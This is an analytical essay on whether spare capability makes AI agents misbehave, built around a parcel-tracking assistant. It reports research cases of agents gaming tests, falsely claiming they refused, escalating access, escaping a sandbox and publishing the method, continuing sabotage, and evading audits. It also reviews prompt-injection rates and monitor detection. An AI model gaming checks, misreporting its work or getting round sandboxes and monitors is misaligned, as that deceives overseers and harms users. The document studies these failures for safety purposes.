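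*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) examined 467 episodes in which coding agents cheated. In 97 per cent of them, the agent noted in its reasoning that the test conflicted with the written specification, so few were innocent mistakes. When the researchers gave some agents a cue that someone might detect cheating, the share of cheating episodes in which the agent considered detection rose from 18 to 53 per cent for DeepSeek and from 17 to 62 per cent for Qwen, but neither model cheated less. A calculating agent might also keep cheating if the expected gain were large enough: on the hard task above, the expected penalty would have to rise from 0.20 to more than 0.65 for honesty to become the better choice. Phan and colleagues describe a case that is harder to explain as calculation, in which Claude Opus 5 wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's protein designs and then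 opened the file in its next action.

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026), telling models that their existence depended on winning a game had little effect on how often they cheated, and the Claude and Gemini models even cheated less. Higher stakes should make a calculating agent more willing to cheat when cheating is the likelier way to win. Models that had cheated once in a series of word games almost always cheated again. This looks like a habit, but a calculating agent would also be expected to repeat the cheating, because it takes less effort once the model has found the hidden answer.

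If cheating is a habit, the rewards given in training matter most. A developer who trains a model on tasks near the limit of its ability, with tests it can game, may reward cheating many times before the model sees a parcel. The model might then cheat in the easy job too, even though cheating would no longer help. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* describes an experiment in which such a habit spread. Researchers trained models on a series of tasks that were progressively easier to game, and some of the models then rewrote their own reward function, which nobody had trained them to do. They did so less than 1 per cent of the time, but further training against gaming didn't eliminate it. The series of tasks was artificial, and it is uncertain whether ordinary training would have the same result.

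## How capable models behave on easy, hard and narrowly defined tasks

A capable model should behave better on easy tasks than on hard ones if models cheat mainly when honest work is likely to fail, and worse if unused ability pushes them to misbehave. Comparing one model on easy and hard tasks is the closest match to the case of the overqualified clerk. Many tests instead give the same tasks to weaker and stronger models, which usually differ in training as well as in unused ability.

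### Weaker and stronger models on the same tasks

In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) gave nine models 20 tasks in simulated customer-service and IT systems. Every run started with a fresh copy of the database, which a program compared before and after the run. A run counted as damaging if the agent made an irreversible change outside the scope of the task, such as deleting an unrelated record or going ahead without a required approval. If the agent got the task wrong by authorised means, the run counted only as a failure.

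Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, did damage on 7 of the 20 tasks. The four most capable models, which included Claude Opus 4.6, did damage on 1 task each, and the four in between on 2 or 3. The more capable models had more ability to spare on these tasks, so if surplus capability strongly increased misbehavior, they should have done damage on more tasks than the others. But most of the trend comes from Llama 3.1 8B. Khurdi had also calibrated the tasks on four of the models, including Llama, which may have raised its count.

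The one task on which Opus 4.6 did damage concerned a change to an IT system that an advisory board had to approve first. The right response was to stop and wait. Opus passed in 27 of 32 runs and overstepped in the other 5, so it was able to do the task properly but didn't always do so. If p is the chance of damage in one run, the chance that k test runs all look clean is

(1 − p)^k

If each test has a 5 in 32 chance of revealing the problem, a single test misses it 84 per cent of the time, so a company that tried the model once before putting it to work would probably have seen nothing wrong. Four tests all miss it about half the time, and it takes 18 to bring the chance of missing it below 5 per cent.

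More capable models don't always behave better. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable successor to Opus 4.6, describes a test in which the testing company Andon Labs had models run a simulated vending-machine business, with instructions warning that only the most profitable agents would survive the year. An early version of Mythos Preview was much more aggressive than Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 and turned a rival into a dependent wholesale customer. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes another test, in which an outside partner had the model continue a research project whose history contained small acts of sabotage. An early version of Mythos Preview was more than twice as likely as Opus 4.6 to continue the sabotage.

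### How training distorts the comparison

A stronger model usually comes with newer training, and developers often change the training to correct faults they found in earlier models. In the equation M = b₀ + b₁C + b₂D, b₁ is the effect of ability on misbehaviour. If training matters too, a comparison between models gives

apparent effect of ability = b₁ + b₃g

where b₃ is the effect of one unit of training against misconduct, and g is how much more of that training comes with each extra point of ability. Suppose each point of ability would add 2 damaging runs per thousand, but the training that comes with it prevents 5. The comparison would show a fall of 3, and it would be easy to conclude that ability makes models safer when it does the opposite. The distortion can also run the other way, since a developer who accidentally rewards cheating will make a newer model look worse for reasons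 unrelated to its surplus.

The history of Mythos Preview suggests that training has a large effect. All the severe incidents Anthropic observed in testing and internal use involved early versions, which predated some of the most effective changes to its training. The final version still took reckless shortcuts when less was at stake, but Anthropic hasn't seen it misbehave as severely.

Incident counts are also hard to interpret, because people give better models harder work and more freedom. Anthropic compares Mythos Preview to a seasoned mountaineering guide, who is more careful than a novice but may put clients in greater danger because they hire her for harder climbs. If a new model oversteps half as often per session but people run five times as many sessions, incidents rise by a factor of 2.5. A rise in incidents might therefore be due entirely to how people use the model. It also wouldn't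 show that the model had more capability to spare than before, since its tasks would have become harder as its ability grew.

Researchers can reduce the problem of training by comparing models of different sizes from one family. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, did this with the Qwen3 models, the largest of which has 32 billion parameters. They wanted to know whether a model's errors are systematic, as one would expect if it were pursuing the wrong goal, or erratic. They used a standard formula from statistics:

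error = bias² + variance

Suppose a parcel will arrive on the 10th. If a model always predicts the 12th, it is off by 2 days every time, so its mean squared error is 4, all from bias. If it instead predicts the 8th half the time and the 12th the other half, its predictions are right on average, but each is still off by 2 days. The mean squared error is again 4, but now it all comes from variance.

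On easy general-knowledge questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were more systematic than those of smaller ones. On the hardest questions they were, if anything, more erratic, though this trend was noisy. The share of error that is systematic can rise while the amount of systematic error falls, so the result on easy questions does not show that a large model with ability to spare develops a consistent wrong aim. For example, a small model might have an error of 0.20, of which 0.08 is systematic, and a large one an error of 0.05, of which 0.03 is systematic. The systematic share is then 60 per cent for the large model and 40 per cent for the small one, but the large model makes less than half as much systematic error. These errors are also mostly wrong answers to factual questions, which are honest mistakes rather than misbehaviour.

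### Easy and hard work for the same model

Comparing the same model on different tasks avoids the differences in training between models. In CheatBench, Claude Fable 5.1 cheated far more on open conjectures than on menial computation. If unused ability pushed models to misbehave, the opposite would be expected, although the two kinds of work differ in more than difficulty.

Hägele and colleagues also compared easier and harder questions within each model, testing Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. They mostly took at least 30 samples per question. Variance made up a larger share of the error when a model reasoned for longer, which it generally did on harder questions. Sonnet 4, for example, gave a different response nearly every time it was asked a particular question about being disconnected.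 If models make unpredictable mistakes mainly on long, difficult work, answering a short tracking query is one of the safer uses for them.

A very capable model might also reason too much about a simple problem and abandon the right answer. Hägele and colleagues divided the answers to each question into those with more reasoning than usual and those with less. Accuracy was about the same in both groups, but the errors in the longer answers were considerably less consistent. Giving models a larger reasoning budget, however, made their errors slightly more consistent. Unusually long reasoning may therefore be a sign that the reasoning has gone wrong, but these results give little reason to think that being able to reason at length is harmful in itself.

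Models sometimes overreach even on tasks that require little ability. Anthropic reports that a researcher asked an early version of Mythos Preview to end one evaluation job that had stopped producing useful results. The model ended all the similar evaluations on the server, including other people's, despite specific warnings to be careful. When another employee asked for help preparing some code, the model posted the result on a public web page against that person's wishes.

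Anthropic also tested the final version on more than 100 programming tasks and scored its behaviour on six measures, including whether it followed instructions and avoided destructive actions. It beat Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 on all six. It still occasionally replaced the user's judgement with its own. In one case, it declined to run a simple text-editing command and rewrote several files instead. Its lowest score was for efficiency, mainly because it read more files than it needed to.

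These cases don't show that spare ability caused the overreach. Showing that would require knowing how often the model oversteps on harder requests with the same access and equally clear instructions. Even when a task is easy, such as ending the right job among many similar ones, a model can misread what its instructions cover.

### When something blocks the work

Perhaps the difficulty of a task matters less than whether anything stops the model from finishing it. The formula from educational testing gives the chance of success when nothing is in the way. If w is the chance that the necessary records and tools are available, the overall chance of success is

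P = w / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

If w = 0.99 and a = 1, a model with no surplus fails about half the time, and missing records or broken tools explain only 2 per cent of its failures. A model with a surplus of 6 fails 1.2 per cent of the time, but these obstructions explain about 80 per cent of its failures. So if the parcel model fails, the cause will usually be something that more ability can't fix, such as a missing record or a tracking system that is down.

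Anthropic gives an example of a model that was obstructed on an easy task. Mythos Preview had to answer a simple question, but the command-line tool it needed returned nothing. The model tried 847 times, with increasingly strange workarounds, such as writing the output into file names. The activity pattern for "frustrated" peaked during the first dozen or so failures, while the pattern for "desperate" built up gradually. In a code comment, the model labelled one attempt a "Desperate hack". Near the end, it drafted and redrafted an apology for not being able to answer.

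In another case, Anthropic gave the model an algebraic inequality that couldn't be proved. The model soon identified the problem as underspecified but tried to prove the inequality anyway. The pattern for "desperate" rose, then dropped once the model switched to proving a trivial version with some variables set to zero. The model reworked this version 56 times and confidently presented an incorrect proof. The same pattern rose as attempts failed in both this impossible task and the earlier simple one.

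| | Nothing prevents success | Success is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Easy task | Asked to end one job, an early version ended many | Tried 847 times to answer a simple question with a broken tool |
| Difficult task | An early version knowingly submitted incorrect proofs in difficult mathematics | Presented a false proof of an inequality that couldn't be proved |

The examples in the table show misconduct in all these conditions except perhaps the broken-tool case, where the model wasted effort but apologised honestly. They don't show how often misconduct occurs in each condition, though Anthropic gives some rates for Mythos Preview and its early versions.

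| Behaviour | Where Anthropic saw it | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Escalated its access when blocked | Training | About 0.2% of episodes |
| Tried to get round network limits and download data for a shortcut | Training | About 0.05% of episodes; about 0.01% succeeded |
| Tried to get round a restriction to achieve a user's goal | Internal use | Under 0.01% of completions |
| Started a helper agent with looser permissions than the user probably intended | Internal use | Under 0.01% of completions |
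| Put confidential information on a web page that outsiders could open | Internal use | Under 0.0002% of completions |

During internal use, the model tried to get around restrictions most often when it lacked the access it needed for a task or when a fault prevented it from finishing. In one case, it had no credentials for a messaging service, so it searched for some. The *Alignment Risk Update* also finds that the model sometimes takes concerning actions to work around obstacles, and that it would misbehave to complete difficult tasks.

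This supports the view that blocked work causes trouble, but less than it may seem to. A model can only get round a restriction if there is one, so nearly every case of this kind will involve an obstacle. Skipping records or making false reports would be a fairer test, because a model can do either whether or not anything blocks its work. In at least one serious case, the model also misbehaved after it had done what it was asked. A simulated user asked an early Mythos Preview to escape from a sandbox, an enclosed environment meant to limit what an agent can reach, and to notify a researcher. It did both, then posted details of its escape method on obscure public websites without being asked.

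Impossible tasks can help measure how obstruction affects a model's behavior. Anthropic asked models to do ordinary office work on a screen after making the requested route impossible, for instance by asking them to forward an email that didn't exist. Cheating could mean writing the email itself and forwarding that instead of telling the user it was missing. Mythos Preview cheated much less than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and instructions that discouraged cheating worked better on it. It also cheated less than all of Anthropic's earlier models on impossible coding tasks. These results compare models and instructions, but they don't compare an impossible task with a solvable version of the same task.

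Researchers could test whether a model misbehaves because it is blocked or because it has more ability than the task needs. They could write easy and hard versions of each task, then make a blocked copy of each, for example by adding a test that contradicts the specification. The same model would attempt all four with the same permissions. If being blocked causes misbehavior, the model should misbehave much more on the blocked copies and about equally on the two unblocked versions, provided it solves both reliably. If unused ability causes misbehavior, the model should misbehave more on the easy unblocked version than on the hard one.

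Surplus ability could still matter once a task is blocked. A weak model whose tool returns no output may soon run out of ideas, but Mythos Preview could think of hundreds of things to try. In other sessions, some of its early versions found real ways past restrictions.

### Security tests that reached real systems

The most serious incidents of 2026 happened during tests of models' hacking ability. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. As is normal in such tests, they ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic adds to its released models.

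Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute deliberately left internet access on, as it did in all such tests at the time. In 9 of 43 runs (21 per cent), the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. With so few runs, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 11 to 35 per cent.

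We can't tell from the label "cybersecurity challenge" how far the models' capability exceeded what these tasks required. The tasks look demanding because the tests were meant to find out how much the models could do, but a challenge that would take a human expert hours may be easy for such a model. Mythos Preview, an earlier model, had already solved all 35 challenges from one standard set in each of ten attempts, and Anthropic no longer considers that set a useful measure of frontier models.

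Even if the surplus capability was large, it couldn't explain why Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 runs and not in the other 34, because the model and its assignment were the same in every run. Blaming the surplus would require evidence that models overstep more often on challenges they find easy. A simpler explanation is that the assignment was to break into computers, so the model only had to be wrong or careless about which ones it was allowed to attack. A model assigned to look up parcels would have to depart much further from its instructions to break into a computer.

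How often such incidents occur seems to depend heavily on the setting. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and found three of the four incidents, or one per 47,000 transcripts. The institute's rate was about one in five. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because Anthropic was looking for unauthorised access to outside systems, while the institute counted any unsanctioned action that affected people or organisations outside the test. But they differ so much that a single rate of misconduct for a model would mean very little without a description of its assignment and access.

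### A more capable model that behaved better

Later models overstepped less in Anthropic's own tests. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that when Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox, Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside it in 39 per cent of scenarios, compared with 3.1 per cent for Mythos 5.2 and 3.3 per cent for Opus 5.5. However, an outside tester saw the intermediate model, Mythos 5.1, use a weakness in a sandbox to read files beyond it, an incident Anthropic rated as low in severity.

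Mythos 5.2 became safer while also becoming more capable. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that it was better at finding security flaws than its predecessor. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates advanced models, judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results can be verified. A more capable model has more surplus capability on the same task, yet Mythos 5.2 overstepped about a twelfth as often as Mythos 5. A larger surplus therefore doesn't have to mean worse conduct. However, Anthropic also changed the training, which may have more than offset any harmful effect of the added capability.

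Mythos 5.2 may also have behaved well because it recognised the test. If it otherwise acted like Mythos 5, it would have had to recognise the test, and behave itself for that reason, in about 92 per cent of scenarios to produce the whole fall:

1 − 3.1/39 ≈ 0.92

If the model had recognised tests as often as Anthropic found in its audit conversations, 43 per cent of the time, this would have reduced the 39 per cent only to about 22 per cent. But a weakened sandbox may be easier to recognise as a test than an audit conversation, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

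### Whether everyday use would reveal the problem

Frontier models have far more ability than they need for most everyday tasks, such as writing emails, summarising documents and answering questions about deliveries. If surplus ability strongly encouraged misconduct, misconduct would be common in ordinary use, but the limited monitoring available suggests that serious cases are rare. Anthropic found unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the Mythos 5.1 completions it monitored, and these actions were aimed at finishing the user's task.

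A completion is a single response by the model, and an agent may produce hundreds in one session. At a rate of 0.01 per cent, a session with 200 completions would have about a 2 per cent chance of containing at least one unwanted action, if the actions were independent. That risk would be worrying in a system that could delete customer records, but it is far lower than one would expect if every easy task created strong pressure to misbehave.

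The argument is much weaker against a modest effect. Among Air Force recruits, ten more points of surplus raised criminal incidents by about 19 per cent of their usual level. Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.01 per cent of completions when the work matches its ability, and 19 per cent more often when the work is easy. A million completions of each kind would contain about 100 cases for matched work and 119 for easy work, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Researchers would need nearly 5 million completions of each kind for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect. To make the comparison, they would also have to sort the completions by how far each task fell below the model's ability.

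The monitored work may not be typical of easy jobs either. Anthropic's staff use Mythos Preview heavily for programming and research, which often demand more of it than delivery questions would. After the security incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further case as severe as the four already known. But the transcripts came from sources such as tests, training and the logs of helper agents, and Claude reviewed only the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. A search like that would miss a parcel model that told customers, without checking, that their packages were on the way.

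Anthropic's routine monitoring also concentrates on serious misconduct. According to the *Alignment Risk Update*, automated monitors select the most worrying sessions, and researchers read about 50 of them a week. In tests, one monitor flagged 96 per cent of a set of conversations chosen for their stealthy misconduct, and 72 per cent of invented examples of harmful private reasoning. It would probably catch a smaller share of slightly careless replies, which may show no sign of bad intent.

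An audit before release can miss even deliberate sabotage if the model rarely has an opportunity to commit it. Anthropic trained a model to put flaws in code only after several sessions that shared the same memory file, and its audit failed to detect this. Its monitoring tools did recognise the sabotage, so they might have caught it while the model was in use. A short audit could likewise miss a tendency that appears only after weeks of dull work with a lasting memory.

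Minor misconduct is also more common than one would guess from the figures for serious incidents. In more than half of all runs in Smyth and colleagues' file reviews, the model left files unopened and didn't say so in its report, and many users would never find out.

Some misconduct becomes visible only when somebody checks what an agent changed. In the task that required an advisory board's approval, three of Khurdi's models did damage in a total of 20 runs. In 18 of those runs, the agent left the request's official status alone but edited a description, plan or note that it shouldn't have touched. The simulator's check recorded all 18 as successes because it tested only whether the agent had achieved the goal and left the status unchanged. In 12 of 16 runs, Llama 3.3 70B made the forbidden change but wrote that it had refused, so anyone who read only its messages would have thought it had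 behaved safely.

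## Using a weaker model, fewer permissions or a different job

To guard against misbehaviour, the parcel company could use a weaker model, which would have less spare capability. It could also remove access that the job doesn't need, which would leave the model less to misuse. Or it could change the job itself, which might remove the incentive to misbehave. Which of these would help depends on what causes the misbehaviour, and each can create problems of its own.

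### Turning away able applicants

In March 1996, Robert Jordan took a written exam for police jobs in Connecticut that included the Wonderlic Personnel Test, which measures cognitive ability. He scored 33. According to the test's manual, the median for a patrol officer was 21, and overqualified recruits might soon get bored and quit. The city of New London interviewed only people who scored between 20 and 27, so it refused to interview Jordan. He sued the city for denying him equal protection of the law.

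He lost, then lost his appeal to the United States Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit in *Jordan v. City of New London* (2000). The judges applied a lenient standard that required only a rational basis for the city's policy, and the manual provided one. Jordan had offered evidence that high scorers aren't more dissatisfied, but the judges held that the city didn't have to be correct. The case shows that such a policy can survive a constitutional challenge, not that it works. The city also wanted to avoid paying to train officers who would soon leave, rather than to prevent misconduct.

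Maltarich, Nyberg and Reilly (2010) tested the belief behind the policy in *A conceptual and empirical analysis of the cognitive ability-voluntary turnover relationship*. According to UConn Today, the news site of Reilly's university, they used a national survey that had measured the cognitive ability of nearly 13,000 young Americans and then tracked their jobs. They analysed the responses of more than 5,000 participants to the follow-up surveys of 1994 to 1998. Abler workers were less likely to quit undemanding jobs. In demanding jobs, the most and least able both quit more than those in between, perhaps because the most able had more offers from elsewhere. *Cognitive Ability and Employee Mobility*, by Khashabi, Kretschmer and colleagues, also found an overall link between higher ability and lower turnover in Swedish records.

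Reilly suspects that able people knowingly take simple jobs for family, location or outside interests. In Deloitte's *Too bad you thought they were too good*, he advises managers to ask such applicants why they want the job. The Air Force recruits had less choice, which would also explain why those with more ability than their jobs needed left more often. An employer who rejects applicants like Jordan is rejecting people who asked for the work, and they are probably the overqualified people least likely to resent it. This offers the parcel company little reassurance, because its model didn't choose its job.

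### Small models for narrow jobs

The closest equivalent to hiring a less able applicant is using a small model trained for one job. The company might do this just to save money. *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a chip for language models, reports an estimate by Belcak and colleagues that a model with 7 billion parameters is 10 to 30 times cheaper to run than one with 70 to 175 billion. They also estimate that small models could handle 40 to 70 per cent of the calls that three agent frameworks make to large ones.

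Small models can also be accurate at narrow work. In *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026), models with fewer than a billion parameters rivalled GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at identifying relations between the people and things mentioned in a text. The researchers had tuned the small models for this task but gave the large ones no worked examples, so the comparison favoured the small ones.

*Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model* (Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues, 2026) compares nine models on five jobs from a real home-automation system. Three are fairly simple, such as working out what kind of request a user has made or which device to switch on. The other two are planning an automation and writing code for it. Claude Sonnet 5 got 95.4 per cent of 280 cases right and cost $12.13. When the researchers kept Sonnet 5 for planning and code but gave the simpler jobs to models running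 on their own computer, accuracy fell only to 93.9 per cent, while the cost dropped to $2.15 (not counting the computer). The best all-round local model was clearly worse than Sonnet 5 only at writing code, where it got 80 per cent of cases right and Sonnet 5 got them all right.

Some of the smaller models made mistakes that don't show up in these averages. In 39 cases, the user named a device that the building didn't have, so the right response was to do nothing. Gemma4 E2B issued a command in 34 of them. Across all nine models, 53 of the 70 commands issued in such cases were for a different device that the building did have. A parcel model with this fault might respond to a mistyped tracking number with the details of someone else's delivery. The smallest model, Qwen3.5 0.8B, never made this mistake, but only because it refused every request to operate a device.

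These are honest errors rather than misbehaviour, but they harm customers all the same. Suppose a switch to a weaker model raises the error rate from e₁ to e₂ and lowers the rate of misbehaviour from m₁ to m₂. The switch reduces total harm only if

(m₁ − m₂) × H > (e₂ − e₁) × h

where H is the average harm from an act of misbehaviour and h the average harm from an error. If errors rise from 1 to 4 per cent of replies and misbehaviour falls from 0.01 per cent to nothing, one act of misbehaviour would have to do more than 300 times as much harm as one error. That is possible if the model can delete customer accounts, but unlikely if it can only quote delivery dates.

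The strongest model also sometimes did more than it was asked. In a live trial, Kasnesis and colleagues asked the system to turn on the living-room lights when the living-room door opened. When Sonnet 5 did every job, the system turned on every light in the house. When local models did some or all of the jobs, it correctly replied that the house had no door sensor. This was one of 46 cases, so it shows only that a more capable model isn't always more careful.

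### Resistance to manipulation

A weaker model might also be easier to manipulate. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that a model will read, as a customer could do in the delivery notes for a parcel. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried such attacks on 19 models doing long computing tasks, and between 3.2 and 41.9 per cent succeeded, depending on the model. Attacks tended to succeed less often on models that scored higher on a general test of knowledge and reasoning, but the correlation was only −0.28, and with so few models the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.65 to 0.20.

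In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed a public competition with 272,000 attempts against 13 models. They found a similar correlation of −0.31, also indistinguishable from zero, and think a model's family and training matter more than its ability. Within the Claude family, however, stronger models resisted better. Attacks succeeded 0.5 per cent of the time against Opus 4.5, 1.0 per cent against Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3 per cent against Haiku 4.5. A company that moved its assistant from Opus to Haiku to reduce surplus ability could therefore have made the assistant easier to manipulate.

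Better instructions can make a larger difference than changing the model. Nguyen and colleagues strengthened the instructions and cut the success rate of a set of often-successful attacks from 58.2 to 14.3 per cent, though this made some models less useful.

### Removing skills the job doesn't use

The company might prefer a capable model without the skills that parcel tracking doesn't need. Such a model is hard to make, partly because some narrow skills seem to require broad training. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) trained small networks to say whether the number of 1s among 16 particular digits was odd or even. When the training also included easier problems, each about four of those digits, 27 of 40 networks learned the task, but none of the 40 did without them, even after 2 billion examples. Michaud and colleagues call the task fairly contrived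 and point out that self-driving cars work without training on a broad body of text.

Skills can also share parts of a network. Michaud and colleagues tried to keep one skill and remove another by removing the neurons that mattered least for the first, but a little retraining could often bring back some of the unwanted skill. Extra training that concentrated the wanted skill in fewer neurons made the removal cleaner.

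Much research on removing abilities from language models concerns dangerous knowledge, such as how to make biological weapons. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a way to move such knowledge into separate parts of a model, which the developer can delete with almost no loss of general ability. But *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) found that existing removal methods fail when someone compresses the model, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that robust removal has been difficult so far. Ordinary skills may be even harder to separate. For example, a parcel model that can't program might also be worse at writing commands for the booking system.

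Even a successful reduction in a model's ability can go too far, because a model that can barely do its job honestly gains the most from taking a shortcut.

### Giving the model less access

Least privilege is a rule in computer security that a person or program should have only the access needed for its task. For the parcel model, the booking system could release only the record that matches the customer's tracking number and reject every other request. The model would keep all its abilities but couldn't issue a refund, even if it tried.

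In *FORTIS*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models limit their own access when nobody does it for them. They gave ten models requests about email, online shopping and computer files. In one test, the model chose from 20 skills, which are written guides that explain how to do a kind of task and how much an agent may do. In the other, it received a suitable skill and chose tools from a list of more than 50. Skills and tools had five levels of access, from viewing to bulk or administrative control, but the models didn't see the levels. Many requests had several workable answers, and the correct one used the least access.

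The models failed in 35.5 to 52.7 per cent of skill choices and 45.2 to 66.6 per cent of tool choices. For seven of the ten models, Li and colleagues classed more than 90 per cent of the tool failures as excessive choices. Here are the results for two pairs of models from the same developers, in per cent.

| Model | Failed to choose the right skill | Failed to choose the right tools | Excessive tools | No usable answer |
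|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 45.5 | 59.3 | 58.8 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.7 | 66.6 | 43.8 | 22.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.3 | 56.8 | 56.0 | 0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 35.5 | 47.4 | 47.2 | 0.2 |

The scoring makes the models' preference for more access look stronger than it is. The failure rate leaves out choices with too little access, which made up about 17 to 29 per cent of all tool choices. A set of tools also counts as excessive if it contains anything outside the smallest sufficient set, even a harmless extra tool. Still, every model chose excessive tools at least 1.5 times as often as insufficient ones.

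Models failed far more often when the request hinted at a broader job than the user needed (75.3 to 87.3 per cent of skill choices) than when it made the necessary access fairly explicit (3.3 to 16.7 per cent). Nobody had told the models to choose the narrowest skill, so some of these failures might disappear with a clear instruction. But in the tool test, models failed in 71.1 to 96.0 per cent of requests close to the skill's limits, even though its documentation set out those limits. Li and colleagues conclude that something outside the model has to enforce a skill's limits.

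FORTIS is about surplus permissions, because every model was given the same overly broad options, whatever its ability. An operator could prevent the excessive choices by removing those options, without changing the model. The results are much weaker evidence about surplus ability. GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5.4-mini at choosing skills, but it chose excessive tools less often. Its failure rate for tools was higher only because it so often gave no usable answer. Opus 4.7 did better than Sonnet 4.6 on both tests. These models also differ in training. Since they only named the tools they would use, the test doesn't show what they would have done with the extra access.

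Tighter permissions are only a partial remedy. A model that can only read tracking records can still tell a customer, without checking, that a parcel is on its way. The restriction also has to fit the request. In the home-automation tests, a rule that allowed only commands to real devices would have let most of the mistaken commands through. If the company removes access that the job sometimes needs, it creates the kind of obstacle that led Mythos Preview to look for credentials, so the assistant should have an approved way to pass a case to a person.

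### Making the job better

For overqualified people, researchers have studied whether more freedom or more interesting work reduces the harm. They usually fit an equation such as

M = b₀ + b₁O + b₂A + b₃(O × A)

where M is misconduct, O is perceived overqualification and A is autonomy. One more point of overqualification then goes with b₁ + b₃A more misconduct, so autonomy helps if b₃ is negative. With invented values of 0.30 for b₁ and −0.05 for b₃, the figure is 0.25 for workers who rate their autonomy at 1 and 0.05 for those who rate it at 5.

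*Perceived Overqualification and Its Outcomes* (Erdogan and Bauer, 2009) studied 244 sales staff at a Turkish retail chain. Overqualification was less strongly linked to dissatisfaction and quitting among those who felt more empowered. Overqualified staff sold more whether or not they felt empowered, so empowerment seemed to reduce the harm without losing the extra sales. But culture may matter, since *Overqualification and subjective well-being at work* (2015) found, in a large European survey, that autonomy protected the well-being of overqualified workers only in individualistic cultures.

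Two studies looked at behaviour closer to misconduct. In *Person–Job Misfit*, the path from feeling overqualified through boredom to counterproductive behaviour depended on how much workers reshaped their own jobs, for example by taking on new challenges. Chang and Jiang (2025), in *The Influence of Perceived Overqualification on Cyberloafing*, surveyed 301 employees in China about personal internet use during working hours. Employees who felt overqualified tended to be more frustrated and, through that frustration, to do more of this, but less so if their jobs gave them opportunities to develop. These are all surveys, and nobody assigned the better jobs at random, so managers may give freedom and development to the people they already trust.

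Nobody seems to have tested a comparable change on a model, for instance by mixing difficult complaints in with routine postcode checks and counting how many checks it skips. Giving a clerk more autonomy may only mean letting her choose the order of her work, but giving an AI agent more autonomy often means giving it more permissions. It would be safer to vary the model's tasks while keeping its access the same.

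### Naming someone responsible

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), however, tested another organisational idea directly on AI agents. Psychologists have long known that people in a group may each leave a problem for someone else to deal with, which they call diffusion of responsibility. The researchers looked for the same effect in teams of nine Claude agents, each with one project manager and eight programmers.

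In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening condition. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Even a perfect program would have to treat 27 of those 28 to reach the 95 per cent target, which would bring the average cost to $1,445. The agents therefore had to decide how much safety to give up to save money.

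Teams gave up more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's, though with Sonnet 4.6 the difference was about 1 point. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program or fix harm they noticed.

When the manager made one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change any file, the share of cases caught rose by an average of 26 points across the five models, although the effect varied between models. Combining this role with a written safety specification was more reliable and raised the share by 32 points. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the combination again worked best, although it closed only part of the gap for Opus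 4.6.

This is stronger evidence than the surveys of workers, because the researchers decided which teams had a safety lead. But they tested only Claude models, and they didn't vary how tedious the work was or how far it fell below the agents' ability. Naming a lead addresses unclear responsibility, not surplus ability. The experiment also shows that good design can mean giving an agent more authority. The lead needed that authority to do its job, so it wasn't a permission surplus.

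### What the parcel company should change

The best remedy for the parcel assistant depends on why it misbehaves.

| Possible cause | Weaker model | Fewer permissions | Different job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure from unused ability | Reduces the cause | Limits the damage | Add harder questions |
| Dislike of repetition | Uncertain | Limits the damage | Mix the tasks |
| Imitation of a resentful employee | Little help, since it reads the same cue | Limits the damage | Remove remarks that the job is beneath it |
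| A score that rewards closing complaints | May miss the trick, but makes more errors | Stop it from closing complaints itself | Score whether parcels arrive |
| Missing records or broken tools | No help | Can make it worse | Let it report the problem and stop |
| Several agents with no one responsible | No help | Limits the damage | Name one agent to check the result |

Restricting access is the best place to start because the company probably won't know in advance why the assistant might misbehave, and tighter permissions limit serious damage whatever the cause. The assistant can stay useful with less access if it can pass difficult cases to a person. Before switching to a smaller model to save money, the company should test it on mistyped tracking numbers and delivery notes with hidden instructions. The assistant could still invent a delivery date after either change, so someone also needs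 to compare a sample of its answers with the tracking records.
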